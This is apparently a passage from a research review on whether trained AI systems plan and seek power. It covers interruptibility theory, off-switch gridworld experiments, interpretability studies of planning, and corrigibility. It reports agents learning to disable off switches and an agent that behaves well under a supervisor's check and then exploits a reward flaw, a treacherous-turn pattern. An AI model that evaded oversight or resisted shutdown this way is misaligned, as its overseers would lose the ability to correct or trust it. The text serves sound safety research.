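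This is the kind of case the convergence argument is meant to help us anticipate, because the system has never met the opportunity before. We can predict what the planner will do from its objective and its model, but for the robot with the table we need to know what happened in training. The contrast is less sharp for neural networks, because a network can carry a response over from one situation to a similar one. A network trained with many red switches might press a new red switch on sight. But it would do so because the new switch resembles the old ones, and it would presumably press a red switch that did nothing just as readily.

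### Why some learners ignore interruptions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) proves that Q-learning does not learn to avoid interruptions, which appears to contradict this example. The paper describes a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it in. The robot then gets the reward for outdoor work only about half the time, so it learns to stay inside, even though the designers still consider the outdoor work more important.

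Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings. When someone presses the button, a separate policy chooses the robot's actions, such as standing still, and the learning algorithm records them as actions the robot took. Orseau and Armstrong call a system safely interruptible if, in the long run, it learns to act as well as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that an operator can override any policy to make a system obey the button, but that doing so may change what the system learns.

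Q-learning is safely interruptible in this sense, but a similar algorithm called Sarsa is not. Sarsa uses the same update, except that it replaces the highest entry in the next state with the entry for the action the system actually takes there. Suppose the delivery robot's supervisor takes over the controls in the corridor and makes the robot stand still, instead of ending the run. The best action in the corridor is still to move on, which is worth 0.81, and Q-learning uses that figure whether or not the supervisor lets the robot move. Its estimate for the direct route settles at 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, above the 0.53 for the detour, so the robot takes the direct route and does nothing about the switch.

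With Sarsa, half of the updates use the entry for standing still. This entry falls towards zero, because standing still leads only to more standing still. The estimate for the direct route therefore drops to about 0.33, and the robot learns to press the switch. Orseau and Armstrong also show that Sarsa can be repaired if its update during an interruption uses an action that its own policy would have chosen, instead of the one that the supervisor imposed.

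The theorem and the example are compatible because the halt is recorded differently in each. In the example, the halt ended the run, so half the time the step into the corridor led to a state with no further actions and no reward, and Q-learning lowered its estimate of that step's value. In Orseau and Armstrong's setting, the step leads to the corridor as usual, and only the robot's next action changes. The learner's behaviour depends on whether the halt is included in the transitions it uses to estimate the value of its actions, so an engineer could produce either behaviour with the same supervisor and algorithm.

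The guarantee also holds only in the long run, and only if the system keeps trying every action in every state, so early interruptions can't be too frequent. Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether every kind of learning algorithm could be made safe in this way. Their robot also gets less reward than it could, since it keeps walking into the corridor when the detour would give more.

They extended the result to an idealised planner, too demanding for any real computer, that learns to act well in every deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. They offer it as a counterexample to the concern, which they attribute to Omohundro and Bostrom, that a superintelligent agent may resist being shut down. It shows that an agent can be very good at planning without resisting shutdown. But it doesn't refute the numbered argument, because the agent plans on the assumption that it will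 choose all of its own future actions, so premise 2 is false of it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) similarly finds that Omohundro's argument that systems will protect their goals doesn't apply to agents that make this assumption. Developers would have to preserve the assumption as the system learned more about the world, because a system that read about its own off switch might come to predict interruptions that its training algorithm had ignored.

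### Interruption experiments

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, tested neural networks on a small grid with an off switch. The agent earns 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for every step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The way to the goal leads through a cell where, half the time, an interruption traps the agent until the episode ends. Stepping on a button disables the interruption. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the grid, gives the direct route as 8 steps and the route via the button as 12. The route via the button therefore earns 38. The direct route earns 42 if the agent isn't interrupted and −100 if it is, for an average of −29.

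A2C, an algorithm that adjusts a policy based on the actions it takes, learned to press the button. As the theory predicts, Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, did not. This result depended on a small change that Leike and colleagues made to their code, which ensured that when the interruption replaced the agent's move left with a move up, Rainbow learned from the move up. If Rainbow had treated the episode as a failed move left, the interruption would have affected its estimates.

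*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications* gives its agents a written description of the layout and each action's effect, without mentioning safety. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) also reuses the off-switch grid, with language models as the agents. An agent that can read a description could in principle work out the value of pressing the button before its first move, which neither A2C nor Rainbow could do.

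Q-learning is off-policy, so it can learn the value of one policy while following another, whereas Sarsa and A2C are on-policy and learn the value of the policy they follow. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) showed that this difference doesn't explain the results, although Leike and colleagues thought it did. The paper compared two on-policy versions of Sarsa. Empirical Sarsa updates on the action the system actually takes next, including any action a supervisor imposes, while virtual Sarsa updates on an action drawn from the system's own policy. Only empirical Sarsa learned to disable the off switch. The behaviour depends on whether the equation that the estimates end up satisfying takes account of the supervisor's changes.

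A second experiment produced behaviour that looks much more like scheming. The system first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. In either place it can complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Proper completion earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earns 1 more in each case. If the system chooses reality, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, at a cost of 3. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs:

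| Algorithm | Where it does the task | Action in simulation | Action in reality | Disables the switch on the off-switch grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Exploits | Yes |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | Yes |

The supervisor repeatedly catches Q-learning and virtual Sarsa, and they never adjust. Empirical Sarsa avoids the supervisor by staying in simulation. The evolution strategy, which tries many variants of a policy and favours those with the highest total reward, finds the most rewarding solution, which is to behave well in simulation, pass the check and then exploit the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt compare this to a "treacherous turn", Bostrom's term for when a system cooperates while it is weak and stops once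 it can get away with it.

But the policy that does this contains only a choice of action for each of three states, so it can't hold a model of the supervisor or an intention to deceive one. The search for a policy that beats the check happened during training, and the policy itself does no searching. Behaviour that evades oversight is therefore weak evidence that a system plans when training has given it many chances to be caught.

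An agent that ignores its off switch because it estimates rewards as if it will always choose its own actions may also fail to protect itself from damage. On another of the grids, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves become random. Q-learning drinks the whisky because its reward estimates leave out these random moves. Langlois and Everitt point out that it would avoid the whisky if the designer recorded the random moves as part of the environment's response, so its behavior again depends on what enters the training data.

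### Systems made of heuristics

The table-based robot is a very simple case of what some researchers expect of trained systems in general. According to shard theory, which Alexander Turner helped develop, reward strengthens whatever internal processes led to it, rather than giving the system the goal of getting reward. Training therefore builds up many heuristics, or "shards", each active in situations like those that formed it.

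*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) discusses an objection to the convergence argument, that a system driven by competing heuristics may not maximise any well-defined final goal. It might seek resources in one context and be indifferent to them in another, so we would have less reason to expect it to pursue power without limit. Fast, intuitive human decisions seem to work somewhat like this.

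Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's first reply is that model-free training doesn't exclude planning. "Model-free" describes only how training changes the policy, so the trained network may still have learned to plan internally when it chooses an action, and some experiments suggest that this happens. Because planning is such a flexible way to solve problems, they expect it in artificial general intelligence, by which they mean AI that does every kind of intellectual work much better than humans.

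The delivery robot example shows why training might favour planning, though it can't show that a network would learn to plan, since a table can't learn to do so. After the switch fails, the planner earns an average of 0.33 per run, while the other robot earns 0.27 until it has relearned its route. The difference would hardly matter if this happened once in ten thousand runs, but if switches failed every week and new ones appeared elsewhere, a system that could work out the consequences would do much better than one that had to relearn everything. We should therefore expect more internal planning in systems trained on many changing tasks than in systems trained to repeat one task.

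In their second reply, they assume for the sake of argument that the system cannot plan at all. Training would still select useful heuristics, and these may include dangerous ways of seeking power. They suggest that the human desire for power over others may partly consist of such heuristics, though they acknowledge that some people may instead plan to gain power.

The switch-pressing habit is a clear example of what this reply describes. It formed only because it was useful, and it removes a form of human control. But it supports the reply only for actions that training can reward many times. A system can practise disabling switches, collecting extra computing time or hiding errors from a reviewer, but not taking control of humanity, which could happen at most once. Heuristics would lead to a takeover only if they extended well beyond the situations that produced them.

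A network trained with thousands of different supervisors could acquire a general tendency to disable whatever interrupts it, which could do great harm if the system had access to important infrastructure. To predict this tendency, however, we would need to know what training rewarded and how the network generalises. The convergence argument shows only that power would serve the system's objective, which isn't enough to make that prediction.

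A system of this kind would probably also make revealing mistakes that testers could look for, such as disabling switches that do nothing. But if developers trained the system until it passed their tests, they might select, as the evolution strategy did, for a policy that behaves well only during tests.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung concede part of the objection. They accept that systems that rely on heuristics may be less prone to extreme forms of power-seeking than people have assumed, though nobody has confirmed this in complex environments. They list building AI that follows heuristics without planning as one possible way to reduce the risk of an AI takeover.

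A system can use both planning and habit, as animals and people do. Dolan and Dayan report that behaviour usually starts out goal-directed and becomes habitual only with long experience. If an AI system works the same way, it will act from habit on the tasks that developers observe most often and plan when it meets something unfamiliar. Evidence that it acts from habit on everyday tasks would then be a poor guide to how it would respond to an unprecedented chance to gain power.

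## Planning inside networks trained without a planner

Work on the puzzle game Sokoban suggests that developers can't keep premise 1 false just by choosing a model-free training method, because such methods can produce more than habits. Researchers examined the internals of a network that had learned the game by trial and error, and found that it builds routes for the boxes, abandons the blocked ones and acts on those that remain. The evidence from language models is more mixed, partly because researchers have used the word "planning" for quite different findings.

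### A Sokoban player with no built-in planner

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and a single bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Pushing each box towards the nearest target often fails because one box may block another's route.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used a model-free method to train a network called DRC on this game. The network's memory is a grid that matches the board, with a set of numbers for each square. Three layers update each square's numbers using those of its neighbours, and the network runs through all three layers three times before every move. Nothing in this design simulates a move or searches through sequences of moves.

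Guez and colleagues preferred to judge planning by a system's behaviour rather than its inner workings. They asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. They expected a planner to cope with unfamiliar puzzles, learn from fairly little data and do better with more time to compute.

DRC did all of this. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of new levels, compared with 84% for a rival network designed to simulate future moves. Although it had trained on levels with four boxes, its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. When it trained on 10,000 levels instead of 900,000, its success rate was only 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels, compared with 33.5 points for a smaller version. Forcing it to stand still for a few steps at the start of a level raised its success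 on harder puzzles by about 5%.

These results don't show how the network chooses its moves. A network that relied on many good heuristics might also solve new levels. Extra time might help such a network simply because information about distant squares needs several rounds of updates to spread across the grid.

### Three standards of evidence

Researchers can look for a plan in a network's activations, the numbers that its units take on as it runs. But finding information there about future outputs is not enough to show that the network plans. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. When it has just printed 2, an observer could probably predict from its activations that it will print 10 four numbers later. Yet the model only has to add 2 each time, so it can reach 10 without representing it in advance.

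Studies of planning inside networks have met three standards of evidence, each more demanding than the last:

- Decodability: researchers can predict a future output from the network's present activations.
- Causation: the activations contain a representation of the future output that helps to bring it about, so changing the representation changes the output.
- Comparison: the network represents alternatives and chooses between them by what each would lead to.

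The model that counts in twos meets only the decodability standard. A driver who follows written directions would also meet the causation standard, because the directions cause the later turns, but the driver may never have compared routes. Only the comparison standard comes close to premise 1, that a system selects actions for their predicted consequences.

### Reading and rewriting a Sokoban plan

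Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined the internals of a DRC network. They count a network as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and acts under their influence. They guessed that the network would represent, for every square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never.

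Bush and colleagues checked this with linear probes. The network holds 32 numbers for each square in each layer. A probe computes a weighted sum of these numbers for each of the five answers, using different weights for each, and predicts the answer with the highest sum. Such a probe is far too simple to solve Sokoban, so if it predicts the player's later moves well, the network has probably already computed them. The probes did much better than similar ones that read the board directly. When the predictions were drawn as arrows on the board, they usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, though often with some flaw, such as a missing arrow.

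They then tried to rewrite the plan. They built levels with a short route and a long route, where the network would normally take the short one. If g is the list of numbers for a square and w is the probe's list of weights for some answer, they replaced g with g + w. They used this to write "never" onto squares along the short route and a direction onto the start of the long one. An attempt succeeded only if the network went on to solve the level by the long route. They tested 200 levels in which the player had two routes and 200 in which a box did:

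| Route rewritten | Success in layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Success with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player's | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% | 28–34% |
| The box's | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 4–32% |

This is good evidence of causation, but the evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker because it consists of individual examples. In one, the arrows first traced an obvious but blocked route for a box, then switched to a longer route that worked. In another, the network changed which box it planned to move to which target. The arrows grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, in several places at once. Bush and colleagues compare this to parallel bidirectional search, which explores from the start and the goal at the same time until the two searches meet.

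They also found an explanation for why extra time helps. When they held the player still for five steps, the network ran 15 more rounds of computation, and the plan that the probes decoded matched the network's later actions more and more closely. During training, the network began to solve more levels with extra time only once the probes could decode its plans reliably.

### Whether the network compares its plans

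In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) study the same kind of network and distinguish having a plan from searching for one. They define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value.

They found strong evidence of a plan. On difficult levels, their probes correctly predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. Rewriting a box's planned direction changed the network's next action as intended about half the time. The figure rose to 82.5% when they counted an attempt as successful if the network followed at least one alternative direction that didn't immediately trap the box. The network often didn't follow an edit that called for a push that would obviously ruin the level, which might mean it was checking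 the consequences. But they had changed only one square, so the rest of the plan may have contradicted the change.

They found little evidence that the network searches, and concluded with low confidence that it doesn't. They couldn't find a value attached to each plan, and the extra time the network needed on a level didn't correlate with the number of positions a standard search algorithm had to examine.

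The following year, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of the mechanism in the network's weights, and it does include a way of choosing between routes. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square. In 59 of them, which they call path channels, a high number means that a box or the player will leave that square in a particular direction. The network builds a plan from these as follows:

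1. It marks a few squares next to the boxes and targets as the beginnings of paths.
2. It extends each path one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. The weights responsible shift a mark to the square that a move in that direction would reach, so they amount to part of a model of the game.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. These spread back along a path and erase it, which lets an alternative emerge.
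4. If two paths leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

In one test, a box could reach its target equally well by going right then down or down then right. Both paths appeared at first, but one was slightly stronger and suppressed the other within two steps. When the researchers cut the connections through which the two directions suppress each other, both paths stayed active. Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the network's success rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5%. The researchers found the same main components in four other networks they had trained separately.

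This meets the standard of comparison, though only for a narrow range of consequences. The network strengthens a route that leads to a target and weakens one that runs into an obstacle. But a route's length doesn't affect its strength, even though training penalised every move. The network usually takes the shorter route because it connects a box to a target sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make the network take the longer of two routes.

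They describe the network as a mesa-optimiser, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained network that is itself an optimiser. That definition requires an explicitly represented objective, and it's debatable whether this network has one. The strength of a path works somewhat like a score, but the preference for short routes comes from how fast paths grow and isn't stored as a value anywhere. Premise 1 holds either way, because the network chooses pushes by where they lead.

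### Looking ahead in chess

Definitions of planning differ on whether a chess network that instantly proposes a move is planning, and there is now evidence about a real network of this kind. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network from Leela Chess Zero on its own, without the separate search that the program normally combines it with. Leela's developers train the network on the results of that search, so its training wasn't model-free, but no one wrote a search procedure into the network itself.

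Jenner and colleagues chose tactical chess puzzles that have one best line of play and are hard to judge without considering later moves. They replaced some of the network's activations with activations from another run. Replacing those for squares where later moves would land had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move. Blocking a single path by which information flows between squares also had an unusually large effect on the odds of the correct move. This is evidence that information about later moves influences the network's choice, but they looked at only one line of play in each position and did not test whether the network compares several.

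In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the chess network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and reported evidence that it considers more than one sequence of moves. How far it looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

A network that looks ahead may still not act on the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles that Leela "forgets", where the correct move emerges partway through the network's layers but isn't its final choice. The paper repeats the look-ahead tests on these puzzles and attributes the failures to learned preferences that override the look-ahead. In Carlsmith's terms, the network has some capability for planning, but its behaviour on these puzzles isn't planning-driven.

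### Planning a rhyme

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many can write out a plan before acting on it, but safety researchers also want to know about latent planning, which happens in a network's internal activations and never appears in its output. Someone who monitored a model only by reading its output would miss such a plan.

Rhyming couplets are a convenient test of planning because the second line has to end with a particular sound and also make sense. A model could improvise until the last word and then look for a rhyme, or it could choose the last word first and write a line that leads to it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, and expected it to improvise. They gave it a first line about a man who saw a carrot "and had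 to grab it", and it replied "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

To see how the model did this, the researchers trained a second network to reproduce its computations with more interpretable components, called features. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The rabbit features promoted the word "like" as well as the final word. When the researchers suppressed them, the model tended to end the line on "habit" and changed the earlier words to fit. Injecting a feature for "green" could make the line end on that word, but only if it was injected at the line break. In 25 randomly chosen poems, injecting features for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end on the corresponding word 70% of the time.

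So the representation caused both the last word and some of the words leading up to it. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan or their method misses some plans. They describe their examples as successes, and estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit", suggest that the model had alternatives, but the experiments don't show that it chose by comparing the lines each would produce.

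### "A" or "an"

Hanna and Ameisen turned this kind of result into a definition. A language model engages in latent planning if it has a representation of a later word or concept that causes it both to produce that word (forward planning) and to produce a context that suits the word (backward planning). In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and this may cause it to write "Austin" later. But it would have written "is" even without that representation, so there is no backward planning.

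One experiment tested models from the Qwen-3 family on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the natural continuation is "an accountant". A model has to settle on the noun before it can choose "an" over "a". The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always wrote "a". The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters got some of the "an" cases right, and only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of them right. All the models did well when the right answer was "a", but this required no planning because "a" is the more common article.

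The models that succeeded had features for "accountant" active before they wrote the article. Setting such features to zero made the models less likely to write "an" when it was correct. In cases where a model had failed, multiplying the features by five made it much more likely to succeed, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Neither change had much effect on sentences that required "a".

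The "accountant" features seem to promote "an" partly through other features that promote "a" or "an". This counts against the simpler explanation that they promote "an" directly because the two words so often occur together. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted the "accountant" features while freezing the rest of the network, most of the effect disappeared. A similar result with "is" and "are" is hard to explain if the model just treats "an accountant" as one long word. When asked how many dogs remained, smaller models could work out the answer but wrote "there are 1 dog", while the largest chose the verb to match the number.

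The same models planned much less in couplets. A model typically began the second line with little preparation. Near the end of that line, features that detect the end of a line of poetry became active, and the model retrieved the rhyme from the first line. When the researchers changed the features for the rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the words the model had written for the old one. The models were planning forwards but showed little sign of planning backwards. The few exceptions were over short distances, such as a feature for "night" that became active before the model wrote "in the night".

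### Disagreement about couplets

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion. They tested 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen-3 models, and called implicit planning "a universal mechanism". To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they averaged its activations over many first lines ending in each rhyme, then added 1.5 times the difference between the two averages at the end of a new first line. One model followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards rhymes with "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", so steering also changed words before the rhyme.

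To measure backward planning, researchers removed the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. If the second line had prepared for its rhyme, the model should tend to choose a word with the right sound even without seeing the first line. All the models did so more often than chance. Lines written while a model was steered towards a new rhyme predicted that rhyme about as strongly as ordinary lines predicted the original one. In a separate test with questions, steering towards an answer that begins with a consonant made all 23 models use "a" more often and "an" less often.

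The two studies agree fairly well about "a" and "an", although Maar and colleagues found the effect in smaller models. They may disagree about couplets because they set different thresholds. Maar and colleagues test whether a line points to its rhyme more than chance would predict, and a little preparation in the last few words could be enough to pass. Hanna and Ameisen test whether a line written for the new rhyme suits it better than a line written for a different one, and that test might miss a small amount of preparation. It therefore seems fair to call planning universal if planning includes preparing for the next word or two, but the couplets don't show that most models compose whole lines around an ending.

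Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all the models, but that word determines the rhyme, so changing the activations there may alter the model's representation of the first line rather than a plan for the second. The line break is a better place to look for a plan. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared the two positions in 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters.

The researchers first used probes to predict the rhyming word from activations at the line break. The probes worked well in the largest model of each of three families, although the word was on average eight tokens away. In ordinary prose, similar probes did no better at that distance than guesses based on word frequency. The researchers then ran each model on a pair of first lines with different rhymes, such as one ending in "fright" and one ending in "fear", and copied activations from one run into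 the other. In Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, copying the activations at the line break produced the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. In every other model it had almost no effect, and the last word of the first line continued to determine the rhyme.

In the other large models, the rhyme could be decoded at the line break, but its representation there didn't cause what the models wrote. It may have been present only because the model had attended to the previous word. Ma and Rui used only five pairs of lines for each model, and they acknowledge that even in Gemma the representation might influence the output only when someone artificially replaces it. But their result shows why probes alone can't establish that a model plans.

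The evidence for each network can be set against the three standards:

| Study | Network | Decodability | Causation | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guez and colleagues | Sokoban network | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Bush and colleagues | Sokoban network | Yes | Yes | Suggestive examples |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024 | Sokoban network | Yes | Yes | No clear evidence |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025 | Sokoban network | Yes | Yes | Yes, between routes |
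| Jenner and colleagues | Leela | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes | Yes, in some poems | Two candidates, but no test of the choice |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3 | Yes | Yes for "an"; mostly just the rhyme in couplets | Not tested |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models | Not tested separately | Yes | Not tested |
| Ma and Rui | 14 open models | Yes, in the larger models | At the line break, only in Gemma-3-27B | Not tested |

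### Planning that nobody intended

The Sokoban network satisfies premise 1, although nobody designed it to. Its training rewarded it only for placing boxes and finishing levels, with a small penalty for each move. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's suggestion of building AI that follows heuristics without planning would therefore require a way to check what the trained network does. Researchers took six years to get from observing planning-like behaviour in the Sokoban network to partially describing its mechanism, and that network has only 1.29 million parameters. The largest Qwen-3 model in Hanna and Ameisen's circuit analysis has about ten thousand times as many parameters.

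It is less clear that the rhyming models satisfy premise 1. A model that writes "like" because its rabbit features are active might be predicting that "like" will help "rabbit" fit. Or it might have learned from many texts that comparisons often come before animals, so that the rabbit features trigger "like" without any such prediction. Suppressing the features would change the line in either case.

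Hanna and Ameisen suggest why such models might plan so little. In the main phase of training, a language model predicts each word of an existing text. If it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", it still continues from the "an" in the text, not from its own mistake. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own outputs has to continue from its earlier choices, which may encourage more planning. Developers now use a great deal of reinforcement learning to train agents, so the weak results for couplets may be a poor guide to how much those agents plan.

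The Sokoban network's plans are about where the boxes and the player will go, and a rhyming plan is about a few words. Such plans aren't yet evidence about power, so they also give us no reason to think that premise 2 holds.

One apparent exception is the Sokoban network's way of gaining computing time, which may be a habit even though the network plans its pushes. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the player sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, usually near the start of a level, even though each step reduces its reward. Circling gives the network more time to compute, and its plan improves faster during these circles than at other times. When the researchers made the network wait six steps at the start, about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared. They describe most of the circling as deliberate, and computing capacity is a standard example of a convergent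 means. But they report no representation in the network of what extra computing time would achieve. Training could have taught the network to circle because circling led to more reward, just as it taught the delivery robot to press the switch.

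## What the plan is about and how far ahead it looks

For a system that plans, as the Sokoban network does, the rest of the argument depends on which part of the world its world model and objective cover and how far into the future they extend. It also depends on whether the objective concerns only results and whether it stays the same from one task to the next.

Carlsmith includes two of these in his conditions for dangerous power-seeking. The system's motivations must include some concern for outcomes in the world, even if only a little. That concern must also extend far enough into the future for the system to gain power and then use it.

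### Subject matter

A plan is about the part of the world that the system's model represents and its objective ranks. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, plans very well, but like AlphaGo it plans only over board positions. Being better at planning doesn't broaden what a system's plans are about. If AlphaZero searched twice as deep, it would only look further ahead in the game.

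It can be hard to say where a game ends, however. Suppose engineers add a chess clock and let the program plan how long to think about each move. Having more time left now helps in almost any position, so the program will move quickly when the choice is easy. It won't tamper with the clock, because in its model the only way to affect the clock is to move. But if the clock ran on a server, and the program could send messages to that server and predict their effects, tampering would become one more option in its search, even though its objective would be the same.

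A system with a narrow objective can also have a broad model of the world. Suppose a system's only objective is to find a proof of one theorem. Its search runs on physical machines, so if it plans using knowledge of data centres, rental prices and passwords, it can work out that more machines would help. A narrow model therefore offers more protection against this kind of planning than a narrow objective does.

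Developers of language models can't easily rely on the system having a narrow model of the world, because, as Carlsmith observes, training on large amounts of internet text is a poor way to limit a system's understanding of its strategic situation. He also notes that a system built only to predict events or provide information may benefit from planning what data to gather and which lines of reasoning to pursue.

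### Time horizon

A system's time horizon is how far into the future it cares about outcomes. Carlsmith gives the example of a coding task that has to be finished in ten minutes. Hacking into many extra computers might help in principle, but there might not be time.

Suppose the agent has ten minutes to run tests that would take twenty on its own machine but five with extra computers. It then has five minutes to get hold of those computers, so if breaking in takes an hour, the plan is useless. If the deadline is instead ten days and the tests would take twenty days, the same speed-up leaves the agent five days to break in. An agent that could break in within two minutes would have an incentive to do so even for the short task. No fixed length of time is therefore safe for every system, and Carlsmith warns that very capable systems could do a lot of harm quickly.

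A longer horizon also makes it worthwhile to sacrifice something now for power later. For example, a system might behave well under observation for months so that its developers deploy it. Carlsmith thinks a short-horizon system would be more likely to give up power once it had finished using that power.

A limit on the horizon helps only if the system can't move the limit. Suppose its objective concerns the state of the world at the end of an episode, which is one run of a task from start to finish. A commenter on *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, an essay sceptical of some common arguments about AI risk, argues that a system that can hack can make an episode last for any length of time. In the commenter's example, the system builds a second AI, which takes over the universe and spends a trillion years working out the best way to end the first one's episode. A fixed deadline, such as noon on Friday,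 would close this loophole unless the objective defined noon only by the system's own clock.

Carlsmith sees no strong commercial argument for systems that look ahead without limit, and he thinks many useful tasks are too short to make large-scale power-seeking worthwhile. But people also want help with longer tasks, such as managing a retirement portfolio or growing a company over five years. A longer horizon could also appear by accident. For example, a system trained to be harmless might learn to minimise harm even in the distant future. Carlsmith expects reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps to produce longer horizons by default, though he thinks developers may find it easier to check a system's horizon than to check most other features of its objective.

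### Results and ways of acting

A system might care about what happens along the way as well as how things turn out. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes distinguishes preferences over future states from all other preferences. Someone who uses preferences over future states to choose between two courses of action considers only the world after the action is over, and typically long after. Other preferences can depend on anything, including what happens during the action.

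Byrnes illustrates this with a restaurant customer who repeatedly pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap back. If the customer cares only about which pizza they end up with, this is as irrational as Omohundro's driver circling between three cities. But if they enjoy making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen, they are buying cheap entertainment. Arguments that a rational agent must act as if it maximised a utility function over future states therefore assume that the agent has preferences about future states.

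The distinction matters for premise 3, that the objective concerns outcomes that power would help bring about. A system that only follows the rule "don't lie" can do so without money or influence, but one that prefers outcomes in which people tell as few lies as possible could use a great deal of both, and might lie to get them.

Byrnes is interested in this because he wants to build corrigible systems. A corrigible system lets people shut it off or change its goals, repairs its off switch if it breaks, and doesn't try to influence whether people use the switch. He doubts that a system with preferences purely over future states could be corrigible. He instead sketches a machine that scores each plan on how well it fits two ideas, "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control", and then combines the scores, perhaps as a weighted average. The second idea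 depends on what happens along the way, not just on the final state, because a machine could take control from people now and return it much later, and the final state would be the same as if they had kept it.

How well a second score for human control restrains the machine depends on the weights. Suppose a plan to run an ordinary factory scores 3 for paperclips and 10 for human control, while a plan to seize the world's steel scores 10 and 0. With equal weights, the factory wins by 6.5 to 5. If paperclips get 70% of the weight, the seizure wins by 7 to 5.1. In both cases the machine chooses between plans by their outcomes, so it meets Carlsmith's condition on outcomes. The score for human control affects whether premise 4 holds, which is that the gain from seeking power outweighs the system's other motives.

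Byrnes accepts that a machine that cared only about paperclips would make more of them, but points out that people have both kinds of preference and still invented rocket engines. He also argues that his machine would not plan to rewrite itself to stop being corrigible, because such a plan would score badly on human control. He leaves open how the machine would apply the idea of human control in situations very unlike those it learned from. He thinks there are very good reasons to expect powerful AI to have preferences about the future, and criticises people who hope to build one that never acts on them.

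He originally called the other kind "preferences over trajectories", meaning whole histories of the world, but dropped the term because it confused readers. One commenter objected that ranking whole histories is still ranking consequences, and cited a finding by Alexander Turner that such preferences would lead to even more power-seeking. This seems right for some such preferences. A system that wants paperclips to exist at as many moments as possible has a preference about the whole history, and power would greatly help it achieve that. So whether such a preference restrains a system depends on which histories the preference favours.

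The same commenter found a problem with preferring histories in which the AI turns off if someone presses the switch. A system could satisfy this preference by making sure that nobody pressed the switch. The commenter suggests that people want their decision to cause the shutdown. Whether it does depends on what would have happened if they had decided differently.

### Persistence across contexts

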